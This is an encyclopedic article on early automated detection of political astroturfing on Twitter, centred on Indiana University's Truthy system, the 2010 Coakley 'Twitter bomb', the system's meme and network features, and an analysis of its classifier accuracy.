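# Early automated detection of political astroturfing on social media, from Truthy onward

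## What astroturfing is and how it reached Twitter

Political astroturfing means running a campaign from one centre while making it look like the spontaneous support of many separate people. The word plays on "grassroots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. It is usually credited to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas, who received large numbers of cards and letters promoting the interests of insurance companies in 1985 and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf. Such campaigns needed paper, stamps and people willing to sign. On Twitter, the short-message service now called X, one person could open a handful of accounts in a few minutes and have them all attack the same candidate.

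In 2010, researchers started building software to detect astroturfing on Twitter. The best-known early system, Truthy, came from a group at Indiana University around the computer scientist Filippo Menczer. The group ran it as a public website during that year's US midterm campaign and used it to judge political messages by how they spread. Later systems judged trending topics, then single accounts, then groups of accounts acting together. From the start, the work was difficult because whether a campaign is astroturf depends on who is behind it, and Twitter's data rarely include that information.

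### Spam, bots, lies and sock puppets

*Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2011), the Indiana group's main account of Truthy, defines political astroturf as campaigns that look like spontaneous grassroots behaviour but are carried out by a single person or organisation. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) focuses on the participants, who "pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently". The two definitions agree on most cases but differ when the participants really are ordinary citizens and only their independence is faked.

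Astroturfing most closely resembles spam. Spammers and astroturfers both create accounts in bulk, impersonate people and post deceptive material. But a spammer usually wants a click, while an astroturfer wants readers to believe that a group agrees about something, because people more readily believe a message that seems to come from several independent sources or from someone they know. Ratkiewicz and colleagues concluded that spam filters of the time could miss astroturfing. Those filters looked for tell-tale content, such as a known bad link, or tell-tale accounts, such as those posting at short and regular intervals. Much of the spread of a successful astroturf message comes from real users fooled by the first few accounts, and these users' accounts look normal.

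Astroturfers may or may not use automation. They can use social bots, which are accounts that software runs wholly or partly and that behave like a person's account, but paid staff can do the same work by hand. Many automated accounts deceive nobody, such as those that post earthquake alerts. Astroturfers can also use sock puppets, which are false identities run by a person who also controls other accounts. People also use sock puppets for reasons unrelated to campaigns, such as discussing an illness away from their colleagues.

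Astroturfing is also distinct from false content. It misleads about how many people are speaking and whether they speak for themselves, but the message itself may be accurate. The Indiana group's use of the word "truthy" blurs this distinction a little. The group borrowed the word from the comedian Stephen Colbert, who coined it for things a person believes because of emotion rather than facts, and applied it to messages that spread in misleading ways, regardless of what they claimed.

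Openly organised campaigning is centrally directed, as astroturfing is, but doesn't hide who is behind it. A union that asks its members, under its own name, to post about a bill on the same day is doing ordinary politics. Activists had used "Twitter bomb" for this kind of open mass posting since 2008, before researchers applied the term to more covert activity.

### Hard cases

In January 2010, during a special election for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts, a website called Patriot Action Network offered its members 30 lists holding 2,758 tweets to copy and paste. Mustafaraj, Finn and colleagues describe the lists in *Vocal Minority versus Silent Majority*. The tweets were aimed mostly at the press. They named 170 accounts of news organisations and journalists, each 24 times on average, and demanded coverage of alleged election fraud. Whoever wrote them kept each list to about 60 tweets,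 roughly Twitter's hourly limit, and varied the wording because Twitter refused successive tweets that were too alike. How many members took part is unknown. The researchers had collected only tweets that named the candidates, so they caught just a few dozen of the prewritten ones.

*Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, separates the authenticity of the citizens in a campaign from the sincerity of the organisation behind them, which depends partly on how open that organisation is about its role. The Patriot Action members were, as far as anyone knows, real people who meant what they pasted. The organiser was partly open about its role, since anybody could find the website, but an editor at the *Boston Globe* who received the tweets could not see the list they came from. The case probably falls outside the Indiana definition,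 since many people did carry out the campaign, but it meets Keller and colleagues' definition if the volunteers passed off the words as their own unprompted ones. The better rule for the phone bank seems to be that scripted tweets are ordinary campaigning as long as the volunteers are real and nobody hides the organiser. Software that reads only the tweets would struggle to apply that rule, because a scripted volunteer drive and a network of bots both produce the same sentences from many accounts at about the same time.

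A zealot who runs two accounts and has each repeat the other fits the definition if he conceals that both are his, because he is one person posing as several. He is unpaid and answers to no one, but the definition doesn't require pay or a minimum number of invented supporters. The trivial scale is a good reason for a platform to care less about him. He would no longer fit the definition if he put his own name on both accounts. Nor would he fit it if he closed one and posted five hundred times a day from the other. He might be a pest, but any reader could see that the posts came from one person.

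Astroturfing can also spread accurate information. If fifty invented voters circulate a candidate's actual voting record, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but the campaign is still astroturf because it misleads readers who take the fifty for neighbours about local opinion. A false rumour that thousands of people sincerely repeat is misinformation but not astroturf, because its grassroots support is genuine.

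### Twitter in 2010

A tweet was a message of at most 140 characters, shown by default only to the sender's followers, the users who had subscribed to that account. A new account had no followers, so it had to reach people in other ways. Twitter offered several, and the detection systems drew most of their evidence from the traces these left.

The most important feature was the retweet, which let users pass someone else's message on to their own followers. Many people still retweeted by copying the text after the letters "RT" and the author's name, and they could alter the wording. Users could also mention someone by writing the account name after an @ sign, which notified that person. A tweet that began with such a name counted as a reply and reached only the person addressed and anyone who followed both that person and the sender. An outsider could use retweets and mentions together to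 map who had passed a message to whom, and Truthy's designers built their system on such maps.

Twitter users labeled their tweets with hashtags, words with a # in front. Clicking on a hashtag brought up other tweets that used it, whoever had written them, so a tweet with a hashtag could reach people who did not follow its sender. Conservatives used #tcot ("top conservatives on Twitter") and progressives used #p2. Twitter also published a list of trending topics, terms that were surging in popularity. Reporters and users treated the list as a rough gauge of public attention, so manipulators had good reason to want their terms on it.

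Researchers had more access to all this than they would in later years. Anyone could use Twitter's API, an interface that lets one program request data from another, to get a live feed of tweets containing chosen words. Approved groups could get the "gardenhose", a sample of all public tweets that grew during 2010 from about 4 million to about 8 million a day. Paying customers got the complete stream, the "firehose". Facebook had more users and arguably more heated political arguments, but many of those arguments took place on private pages that only the company's staff could study. This difference in access is largely why the early research is about Twitter.

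### The Coakley "Twitter bomb"

The case that prompted the Indiana group's work came from that same Massachusetts election, held on 19 January 2010 to fill the seat of the late Ted Kennedy. Two weeks before the vote, a *Boston Globe* poll put Martha Coakley, the Democrat and the state's attorney general, ahead of the Republican Scott Brown by 50 per cent to 35. A week before the vote, a Rasmussen poll had it at 49 to 47. On 12 January, Eni Mustafaraj and Panagiotis Metaxas, computer scientists at Wellesley College near Boston, noticed that both names were trending on Twitter. From the next day until 20 January they collected every tweet containing "coakley" or "scott brown", a total of 234,697 tweets from 56,165 accounts.

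Among the websites these tweets linked to, the researchers noticed coakleysaidit.com, which had been registered only on 15 January. Science News reported that 1,112 tweets pointed to it. The site carried recordings of a Coakley speech, taken out of context to support the false claim that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms, and asked visitors to sign a petition. The links led back to nine accounts with names such as @CoakleySaidWhat and @CoakleyAgainstU, all created on 15 January within 13 minutes (15 in the researchers' later retelling). Over 138 minutes that day, the nine accounts sent 929 tweets to 573 users. Each tweet carried the link, so about 180 of the 1,112 must have come from other people.

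Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017), in *The Fake News Spreading Plague*, explain that the tweets were replies, the only kind of message that an account without followers could be fairly sure somebody would read. About four hours passed between the creation of the accounts and their first tweets, and 96 per cent of the recipients had tweeted about the election during those hours. The operators had presumably spent the time collecting the names of people who were already interested in it. Of the 573 recipients, 143, or about a quarter, passed the message on. One was John Carney, a journalist then at CNBC and a Twitter user since 2007, who added the comment "Wow! Political Tweetbots!" He had recognised the tweets as automated but still spread the accusation, although he removed the link.

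Mustafaraj and Metaxas estimated an audience of 61,732 by counting the followers of those who retweeted the message. That is the number of accounts in whose feeds it could have appeared. Nobody measured how many people read it. Lever (2012), in the AFP report *'Twitter bombs' may deliver late election surprise*, misreported the figure as a count of retweets, saying the tweets were "retweeted 60,000 times".

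Twitter's defences partly worked. Nine accounts each sending the same thing nearly once a minute looked like spam, and the company suspended them all. But retweets by ordinary users stayed up, because in 2010 a retweet was a separate copy of the original. Under Twitter's later design, a retweet disappears along with the original.

The message could also persist in Google's search results. For some years pranksters and partisans had practised "Google bombing", linking the same phrase to a chosen page from many websites so that a search for the phrase would bring the page up. Searches for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush through 2006. By the 2008 elections Google had adjusted its rankings, and a search for a candidate mostly returned official sites and Wikipedia. Then in December 2009 Google began inserting "real-time" results, chiefly tweets, near the top of the first page within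 minutes of their posting. In *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes*, their original paper on the affair, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2010) argued that this put fabrications and smears on the first page when they could never have earned a place there otherwise. Their experiments showed that Google held back tweets from accounts that looked like spammers' but displayed the same text once an unsuspected user had retweeted it, so the 143 users who willingly retweeted the message had in effect got it past Google's filter.

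The link's own ranking is less certain. Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams*, say that it reached the top of Google's results page for "martha coakley". The screenshot that Mustafaraj and Metaxas reprinted in 2017 shows tweets attacking Coakley in a prominent spot, but it is dated 12 January, three days before the nine accounts existed. It is good evidence that partisans could get into real-time search results by repeating themselves often enough, but it can't show where this link ranked.

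The Wellesley researchers could not at first identify who was behind the campaign. Well after the election, they found that the website was registered in the name of the American Future Fund. FactCheck.org's profile *American Future Fund* describes a conservative advocacy group with roots in Iowa, founded in 2007 by Nick Ryan, a longtime adviser to a former Republican congressman. Lever states that the campaign came from a conservative group in Iowa, but the registration ties the group only to the website. It is an inference that the same people ran the nine accounts, though a strong one, because the site and the accounts appeared on the same day and the accounts did nothing but advertise the site.

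Metaxas told Lever that he could not say whether the bomb had made a measurable difference, but that one like it could matter in a race decided by a few hundred or a few thousand votes. Brown won by about 107,000 votes, and the 61,732 potential readers could have lived anywhere.

In Wellesley College's *New Paper Discusses How Social Media Manipulation Affects Voter Perceptions* (2012), Metaxas defined Twitter bombing as creating many accounts and using them to send many unsolicited tweets to unsuspecting users in a short time. Menczer heard the pair present their findings at the Web Science conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, in April 2010, guessed that there were many more such cases, and began the Truthy project. Both Truthy papers by Ratkiewicz and colleagues use the case as their motivating example and misdate the election to 2009.

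Luck had played a large part in the discovery. Two researchers happened to be recording the relevant keywords that week, and they then spent further weeks going through the results by hand. Menczer's group wanted a system that would detect such campaigns automatically.

### How a classifier learns, and how to score one

A trained classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort items into classes. In this research the items are memes, meaning any traceable unit of content: a hashtag, a link, a mentioned user name or an exact phrase. Researchers first collect memes and have people label them, for example as "astroturf" or "ordinary". They then describe each meme with numbers called features, such as how many accounts posted it or how often the same two accounts retweeted each other. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features. The rule might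 be that memes with few accounts and many repeated exchanges are usually labelled "astroturf". Finally, the researchers test the rule on labelled memes kept out of the training, because a rule can fit its training examples perfectly and fail on others.

The labels a classifier treats as correct are known as ground truth, and for astroturfing they are hard to verify. Keller and colleagues note that the extent of astroturfing is hard to judge without evidence such as the verified identities of the people behind it. In the Coakley case, a domain registration provided some of that evidence, but only late. In most cases, a person looks at the accounts and judges whether they are astroturf, and the classifier learns to reproduce that judgment.

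An invented example shows how the scoring works. Take 1,000 political memes, of which 50 are astroturf, and a classifier that flags 80.

| | Astroturf | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that should have been flagged, here 40 of 80, or 50 per cent. Recall is the share of items that should be flagged that the classifier does flag, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags by mistake, here 40 of 950, or 4.2 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all items that it classifies correctly, here 950 of 1,000, or 95 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would score the same.

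Most classifiers give each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more astroturf memes but also wrongly flags more ordinary ones. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the "area under the curve" that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen astroturf meme scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the astroturf meme scores higher in 42,750 of them.

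The base rate is the share of all items that are astroturf, here 5 per cent. Precision depends heavily on it, but recall, the false positive rate and the AUC do not. Suppose the same classifier is run on 100,000 memes, of which only 100 are astroturf. It still catches 80 per cent of the astroturf, or 80 memes, but it also flags 4.2 per cent of the 99,900 ordinary memes, or about 4,200. Fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged memes are now astroturf.

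## How Truthy turned a stream of tweets into networks

To judge political messages by how they spread, the Indiana team's software had to pick political tweets out of Twitter's traffic, group those with the same message, and record which accounts passed each message to which others. Ratkiewicz and colleagues describe these steps most fully in their November 2010 preprint.

### Which tweets the system kept

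Truthy collected its tweets from the gardenhose, a sample of 4 to 8 million tweets a day. A research group could not enlarge the sample by opening a second connection, because every gardenhose connection delivered the same tweets. The Twitter engineer John Kalucki explained this in reply to Svensson (2009) in *Streaming API*, a developer forum thread, and added that the sampling proportions could change at any time. McKelvey and Menczer (2013) report in *Design and Prototyping of a Social Media Observatory* that the team's feed held about 10 per cent of public tweets by 2013.

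In 2010 the team did not know how Twitter picked the sample, and planned to find out by posting memes of known size and shape and checking how much of each appeared in it. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter (2018) later reported in *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* that selection depended only on the millisecond at which a tweet reached Twitter's servers, so anyone who could time posts that precisely could influence what researchers saw. The 2010 feed may not have worked the same way.

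The first filter kept only tweets that contained one of about 2,500 keywords. The team compiled the list by hand from the names of all candidates for federal office, common variants of those names and the candidates' known Twitter accounts. They added the 100 hashtags that appeared most often alongside #tcot and #p2 in the last ten days of August 2010. Users tended to put several hashtags in a tweet, so a tweet on an unlisted topic would often carry a listed tag as well. The filter still excluded any smear or tweet about a governor's race that contained none of the keywords.

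The software then sorted the remaining tweets into memes. Statistical methods for finding topics in text struggled with messages this short, so the team relied on four markers that a program can read directly:

- A hashtag groups all tweets that carry the same tag, such as #desen for the Senate race in Delaware.
- A mention groups all tweets that name the same account after an @ sign.
- A link groups all tweets that contain the same web address.
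- A phrase is the whole text of a tweet, after the software has removed links, punctuation and Twitter's own markup.

A tweet with two hashtags and a link belongs to three memes, and to a fourth through its wording. Someone who tried to disguise a repeated sentence by posting it fifty times with different hashtags and links would still produce a single phrase meme. But changing a word each time, much as in the Patriot Action lists, would produce fifty phrase memes.

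A second filter counted each meme's appearances over the past hour, because storing every hashtag and phrase would have overloaded the database. Once a meme passed five appearances, the software treated it as "activated" and stored the tweets that contained it until the rate fell again. This count required tweets in chronological order, which the gardenhose did not guarantee. The software therefore held 1,000 tweets in a queue, released the oldest first, and discarded any that still came out of order.

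Five sightings an hour in the sample imply around 50 on Twitter as a whole if the sample was a tenth of all tweets, so the threshold was higher than it looks. The Coakley bomb would have passed it easily, since a tenth of its 929 tweets, spread over 138 minutes, comes to about 40 an hour. A slower campaign that posted thirty times an hour for weeks would have averaged three sightings an hour, and the system would have stored it only intermittently.

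Between 14 September and 27 October 2010, the system collected about 305 million tweets, or nearly 7 million a day. Of these, 1.2 million contained a political keyword. About 600,000 of those also contained an activated meme and went into the database, roughly one in every 500 tweets collected.

The team had first tried a more complicated test that looked for sudden growth. It used the logarithmic derivative, a measure that Ratkiewicz, Fortunato and colleagues (2010), in *Characterizing and modeling the dynamics of online popularity*, had applied to Wikipedia articles:

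(x<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t−1</sub>) / x<sub>t−1</sub>

For Truthy, x<sub>t</sub> was the number of mentions of a meme in the current hour and x<sub>t−1</sub> the number in the hour before. On Wikipedia, the number of links to the article on the singer Jennifer Hudson doubled when she won an Academy Award, which gives a value of 1. The measure puts large and small topics on the same scale, which was a drawback on Twitter. A meme that goes from one mention to four scores 3, while one that goes from 1,000 to 1,500 scores 0.5. Many of the bursting memes were tiny, so the team added a second rule based on a meme's share of all tweets in the past hour. They found choosing parameters for both rules too complicated and settled for a threshold of five mentions. Badger, in *How Truthy is the Twitter Torrent?*, reported the week after the launch that the system looked for memes that suddenly surged or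 that took up a significant fraction of Twitter's traffic. That sounds like the earlier pair of rules, so the team may have switched to the threshold after the site opened.

### From tweets to arrows

The stored tweets went to Klatsch, the team's general framework for analysing social networks. Klatsch represents any such network as a series of timestamped events involving actors, who are the users, and memes. In the team's example, Bob posts a tweet with the hashtag #oilspill and a link to bp.com, which connects him to both memes. Alice then retweets him, which connects her to Bob and to the same two memes. Every event adds one unit of weight to the connections it involves, and the timestamps let researchers replay the network's growth. The team chose this abstract form so that an analysis written for Twitter would also run on data from other sites. Their diagram of the system includes inputs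 from Yahoo Meme and Google Buzz, two short-lived rivals of Twitter.

For each meme, Klatsch built a diffusion network with one node per account. An edge from A to B means that B retweeted A or that A mentioned B, so edges follow the presumed movement of information. An edge's weight is the number of these retweets and mentions.

A mention is weaker evidence than a retweet that information moved from one user to another. A user who retweets a message has seen it and chosen to pass it on, but a user who is mentioned may never notice the message Twitter puts in their feed. Klatsch nevertheless added retweets and mentions into the same weight, so 200 mentions that a senator never read counted as much as 200 retweets.

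Retweet and mention arrows can also form quite different patterns, so combining them in one network blurs the difference. In *Political Polarization on Twitter*, Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011) studied gardenhose data from the six weeks before the midterms. Retweets split the users into a left-wing and a right-wing camp, while mentions ran across the divide, perhaps because partisans deliberately posted where their opponents would see it.

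Klatsch identified retweets and replies from the structured metadata that Twitter attached to each tweet, because the text could be ambiguous, for instance when it marked a tweet as a retweet of several people. But the metadata covered only retweets made with Twitter's own retweet feature, and the team acknowledged that they might miss retweets that users copied by hand. Klatsch presumably counted a copied retweet as a new post, which would have made it look as if more people had started the meme independently.

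The metadata also omitted retweet chains. Suppose B retweets A, and C sees the message through B and retweets it too. Twitter recorded that C had retweeted A, so Klatsch drew an arrow from A to C, leaving B out. In a later study, *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024), DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, including Menczer, rebuilt likely chains by assuming that people tend to reshare from accounts that have many followers or that shared the message recently. They then compared how many retweets each account earned in the original network and in the rebuilt ones. On Twitter data, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.19 to 0.33, where 1 would mean an identical order. Nobody can check the rebuilt chains against the true ones, so the result shows how sensitive such networks are to the method, but not which version is right. Twitter's simplification helps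 in tracing astroturf because every retweet arrow starts at the account that posted the message, but it makes an accomplice whose job was to relay the message hard to see.

### Degree and strength

An account's degree is the number of its arrows, and its strength is the sum of their weights. Klatsch calculated each separately for incoming and outgoing arrows. Ratkiewicz and colleagues illustrate the measures with a network of three accounts. The arrows from A to B, A to C and B to A each have weight 1, and the arrow from C to B has weight 2. This network could result from B and C each retweeting A once, B mentioning A once, and C mentioning B twice. The table adds an invented pair, X and Y, in which Y has retweeted X 200 times.

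| Account | In-degree | Out-degree | In-strength | Out-strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

B receives arrows from two accounts, so its in-degree is 2. C's arrow has a weight of 2, so B's in-strength is 3. The four weights in the three-account network add up to 5, so the mean edge weight is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The network of X and Y has a single arrow with a weight of 200, so its mean edge weight is also 200.

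X's out-strength alone would not look odd. If 200 people each retweet a politician's tweet once, the politician also has an out-strength of 200. But the politician's out-degree is 200 as well, and the mean edge weight in that network is 1.

Klatsch had its own small programming language for writing further measures. One sample program measures how much an account dominates what its audience receives about a meme, by averaging its share of the messages each recipient gets. Account A sent one of the three messages that reached B and the only one that reached C, so its average share is (1/3 + 1) ÷ 2, or two thirds. Account X's share is 1, because Y heard about the meme from nobody else.

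A heavy edge is a reason to look more closely at two accounts, but it doesn't prove that they are fake. A devoted fan may retweet everything a candidate posts, and if two people quarrel for a week and each replies to the other 100 times, the network will have two arrows of weight 100 between them. Menczer told Badger that when the team examined heavy traffic between a few users, they "sometimes" found fake accounts.

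Sampling removes light edges more often than heavy ones. In a random tenth of all tweets, an edge of weight 200 shrinks to about 20 and still stands out. An edge of weight 1 disappears nine times in ten, and there is a 59 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the five events in the three-account network. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020) measured such losses on another Twitter feed in *Variation across Scales*. A sample with 53 per cent of the tweets still contained 74 per cent of the users, presumably because people who posted often were likely to appear at least once. The structure of the networks, however, changed significantly. Truthy's networks must have lost many of the people who passed a message on once and kept most of the pairs who did so constantly. This may help explain why the team could still classify memes well from a sample, although they knew that sampling distorts networks.

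### The 31 features

For each meme, the team gave the classifier 31 features. (The preprint says 32, but the features in its table add up to 31.)

| Features | Number |
|---|---|
| Number of accounts and number of arrows | 2 |
| Mean degree, mean strength and mean edge weight | 3 |
| Highest in-degree, out-degree, in-strength and out-strength | 4 |
| The account that holds each of these four maximums | 4 |
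| Standard deviation and skew of the same four measures | 8 |
| Mean and largest size of the connected components | 2 |
| Injection points | 1 |
| Clicks on the website's "truthy" button | 1 |
| Mood scores | 6 |

Most of the features describe the shape of the network. A connected component is a set of accounts linked by arrows, directly or through other accounts. If ten bots post a message and nobody reacts, the network is ten isolated points, but if the message spreads, a large component forms. Mean edge weight was the obvious way to find accounts that kept promoting each other. The highest out-degree and out-strength identify the busiest broadcaster, and the highest in-degree and in-strength identify the account that received the most attention, such as a popular user whom bots were trying to recruit. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is. In the politician's network, one account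 has an out-degree of 200 and the other 200 accounts have 0, so the skew is extreme.

The four features that identify an account could help a classifier recognise an offending account from its training examples, but they would not help it detect a new one.

Some of these measures would have missed the Coakley bomb. Its nine new accounts sent 929 replies to 573 people, so the arrows from those replies had a mean weight of at most 1.6, close to that of an ordinary conversation. Out-degree would have been more revealing, because the accounts contacted more than 60 people each on average.

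An injection point is a tweet that contains the meme and is not a retweet. The team expected organic memes to have more of them, because many people react to a news event independently while a campaign starts from a few accounts. The team defined the measure by tweets but justified it by the number of "originating users". The operators of the Coakley bomb would have contributed 929 injection points if one counts tweets, but only nine if one counts accounts. Contrary to its expectation, the team also found that some truthy memes had many injection points with few or no connections between them. A high count is therefore weak evidence that a meme is organic unless one also knows how large the components are.

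The mood scores came from a tool called GPOMS, whose code was supplied by Johan Bollen, a colleague at Indiana. It rates a text on six dimensions: calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy. *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (2010) explains that the tool's designers started with 72 mood terms from a psychological questionnaire. They expanded these to 964 by checking which words appeared near them in a huge collection of short word sequences that Google had gathered from the web. For example, if web pages often contained "I feel cheerful and chirpy", then "chirpy" in a tweet would add to the happiness score, in proportion to how often the two words occurred together. The software then scaled each meme's six scores to a fixed overall length. This preserved the mixture of moods but not their intensity, so a meme with irritated tweets and one with furious tweets could receive the same scores.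 Besides studying astroturf, the team hoped to learn whether memes that make people angry spread faster. By 2013 they were using a simpler tool on the site that looked for positive and negative phrases.

The list leaves out account age. Menczer told Badger that it would be very suspicious if the ten users producing the most traffic had all joined within the past six hours. The team named account age as something to add later. It would have exposed the nine Coakley accounts, which were only hours old.

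### The public website

Indiana University announced truthy.indiana.edu on 28 September 2010, five weeks before the election. *Truthy* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2011) describes the site's overview page, which listed the memes, each with a miniature chart of its traffic and a thumbnail of its network. Visitors could sort the list by the number of users, tweets, retweets or injection points, by tweets per user, or by the size of the largest component. Sorting by tweets per user quickly brought up memes that a few accounts were pushing hard.

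Clicking on a meme opened a page with its tweets, statistics and mood scores, a timeline, a map of where the tweets came from and a drawing of the diffusion network. The drawing used a force-directed layout, which pulls connected accounts together and pushes others apart, making separate communities easy to see. In the team's published drawings, retweets are blue and mentions are orange, a distinction that the edge weights do not preserve. The network for @senjohnmccain, a legitimate meme, had one cluster of people retweeting the singer Lady Gaga about the ban on openly gay soldiers and another of people mentioning Senator John McCain.

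A button at the top of the page let visitors mark the meme as "truthy". The team wanted to use the clicks as evidence for the classifier, but when the site opened, it showed no other judgment of whether a meme was truthy. The Register's *Tweety profs offer political smear-meme 'truthiness' ratings* (2010) pointed out that the team's code could find political memes but could not determine whether they were truthy, and that astroturfers could use the button to discredit their critics.

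A week after the launch, The Next Web's *Truthy Is What Political Meme Tracking Should Be* (2010) reported that some 86 people had marked #tcot as truthy. Many of them may have clicked because they disliked the conservatives who used the tag. Ratkiewicz and colleagues later counted only 304 clicks across all memes and found that they mostly tracked a meme's popularity. If that total includes the 86, #tcot received more than a quarter of all clicks.

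The site's wording may have added to the problem. According to Slashdot's *The Science of Truthiness* (2010), Truthy's FAQ defined a truthy meme as one that "relies on deceptive tactics to represent misinformation as fact". Visitors who followed this definition would have asked whether a claim was false, while the reviewers who labelled memes for the classifier considered how the accounts were behaving. A visitor's click could therefore disagree with a reviewer's label even when both were right.

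The team kept extending the site after the election. In 2011, according to BioSpace's *National Science Foundation Awards Indiana University's Truthy Team $905,000*, visitors could enter any tracked hashtag and a time period, and the system would make a video of the meme spreading and upload it to YouTube. By 2013, McKelvey and Menczer were offering 90 days of statistics for download, and visitors reported suspicious memes by tweeting about them in a format the software could read.

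## How well Truthy's classifier worked

Truthy's 31 features describe a meme but do not show whether it is astroturf, so Ratkiewicz and colleagues at Indiana University labelled memes by hand. They trained and tested their classifiers on 366 of them.

### The training memes

The reviewers were the paper's authors and a few volunteers. In the first round they looked at randomly chosen memes and sorted them into three categories. They were to call a meme "truthy" if a significant portion of its users appeared to be spreading it in misleading ways. The instructions gave three examples of this:

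- Several of the accounts looked like robots or sock puppets.
- The accounts seemed to follow only other accounts that spread the same meme.
- Users repeatedly replied to or retweeted only others who had tweeted the meme.

In a "legitimate" meme, several non-automated users were talking about a topic. The third category, "remove", was for memes that were not in English or had nothing to do with US politics, such as #youth. The team left these out of training and testing. Reviewers disagreed about a few memes, which the whole group then discussed until they reached a consensus.

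The first round produced 252 usable memes, of which 231 were legitimate and only 21, or 8.3 per cent, were truthy. A classifier can't learn much from 21 examples, so the team trained a first classifier on the labelled memes, ran it on unlabelled ones, and gave the reviewers those it predicted to be truthy. The reviewers judged 40 of them truthy and 74 legitimate. The paper gives the number of added memes as 103, which is presumably a mistake, because 40 and 74 make 114, and that is the number needed to bring the total to 366.

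Truthy memes made up 35 per cent of this second batch, about four times their share in the random one, so even the first classifier did better than chance. The reviewers knew these memes were more likely to be truthy, which may have influenced them, but they still overruled the classifier on 74 of the 114.

The final set had 61 truthy and 305 legitimate memes. The second round made it less like ordinary political traffic. Forty of the truthy memes were included because they resembled the first 21. A campaign that looked quite different could have entered only through the random round, so the test probably overstates how well the classifier would catch unfamiliar kinds of astroturf. But the first classifier had mislabeled all 74 legitimate memes from the second round as truthy, so the final set probably had more than its share of difficult legitimate memes.

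### Two learning algorithms

The team tried several algorithms from Weka, a free machine-learning package, and reported results for two well-known ones.

The first was AdaBoost with decision stumps. A decision stump is a rule that asks one question about one feature, such as whether the mean edge weight is above 3. One stump is usually a poor classifier, so AdaBoost combines many. It starts by giving all the training memes equal weight and picks the stump that makes the fewest errors. It then raises the weight of the memes that this stump got wrong until they make up half of the total, which forces the next stump to concentrate on them, and repeats the process. At the end all the stumps vote. A stump that misclassifies a share e of the weighted memes gets a vote of

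½ ln((1 − e) / e)

A stump that gets 20 per cent wrong has a vote of 0.69, one that gets 40 per cent wrong has a vote of 0.20, and one that does no better than a coin toss has a vote of zero.

The second algorithm was a support vector machine (SVM). It treats each meme as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and looks for a boundary between the truthy and legitimate points. Many boundaries may separate them about equally well, so the SVM chooses the one with the widest empty margin on either side, with a penalty for points on the wrong side. An SVM relies on distances, so a feature that runs into the thousands can outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1. The team did not put its features on a common scale, which may have made the SVM less accurate. Scaling does not affect stumps, which only compare a feature with a threshold.

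The team tested both algorithms with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the memes into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until each part had served once as the test set. They also ran both algorithms on data resampled to make the two classes similar in size.

| Measure | AdaBoost | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 92.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy on the resampled data | 96.4% | 95.6% |
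| AUC on the original data | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| AUC on the resampled data | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Accuracy makes all four results look better than they are, because most of the memes were legitimate. A program that labelled every meme legitimate would have been right about 305 of the 366, or 83 per cent. Without resampling, the SVM was only five percentage points more accurate. Its AUC of 0.77 means it ranked a random truthy meme above a random legitimate one about three times in four.

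### What AdaBoost caught and missed

For AdaBoost, the team also published the individual counts. Without resampling they were:

| | Flagged as truthy | Cleared as legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy | 45 | 16 | 61 |
| Legitimate | 11 | 294 | 305 |
| Total | 56 | 310 | 366 |

AdaBoost made 27 errors, compared with 61 for a program that labelled every meme "legitimate". Its recall was 45 of 61, or 74 per cent, and its precision was 45 of 56, or 80 per cent. These figures are rough because there were so few truthy memes. If the memes were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be 62 to 83 per cent for recall and 68 to 89 per cent for precision.

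Ratkiewicz and colleagues considered a missed truthy meme worse than a false alarm, and reported a worst-case false negative rate of 4 per cent. (Their preprint gives 5 per cent for the same table.) They calculated the 4 per cent by dividing the 16 truthy memes that AdaBoost missed by all 366 memes. The false negative rate is usually the share of truthy memes that a classifier misses, which here is 16 of 61, or 26 per cent.

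### The 96 per cent headline

The preprint of November 2010 and the conference paper of 2011 contain the same results, but the preprint's introduction promises "around 90% accuracy", while the paper's abstract has "better than 96%". The higher figure comes from the resampled run:

| | Flagged as truthy | Cleared as legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy | 165 | 6 | 171 |
| Legitimate | 7 | 188 | 195 |
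| Total | 172 | 194 | 366 |

This table has 171 truthy cases, but the team had only 61 truthy memes, so at least 110 cases must have been repeats or artificial variants of others. Ratkiewicz and colleagues say they resampled the training data. If they had resampled only the nine parts used for training in each round, the test cases across all rounds would still have included exactly 61 truthy memes. They must therefore have resampled the whole set before dividing it.

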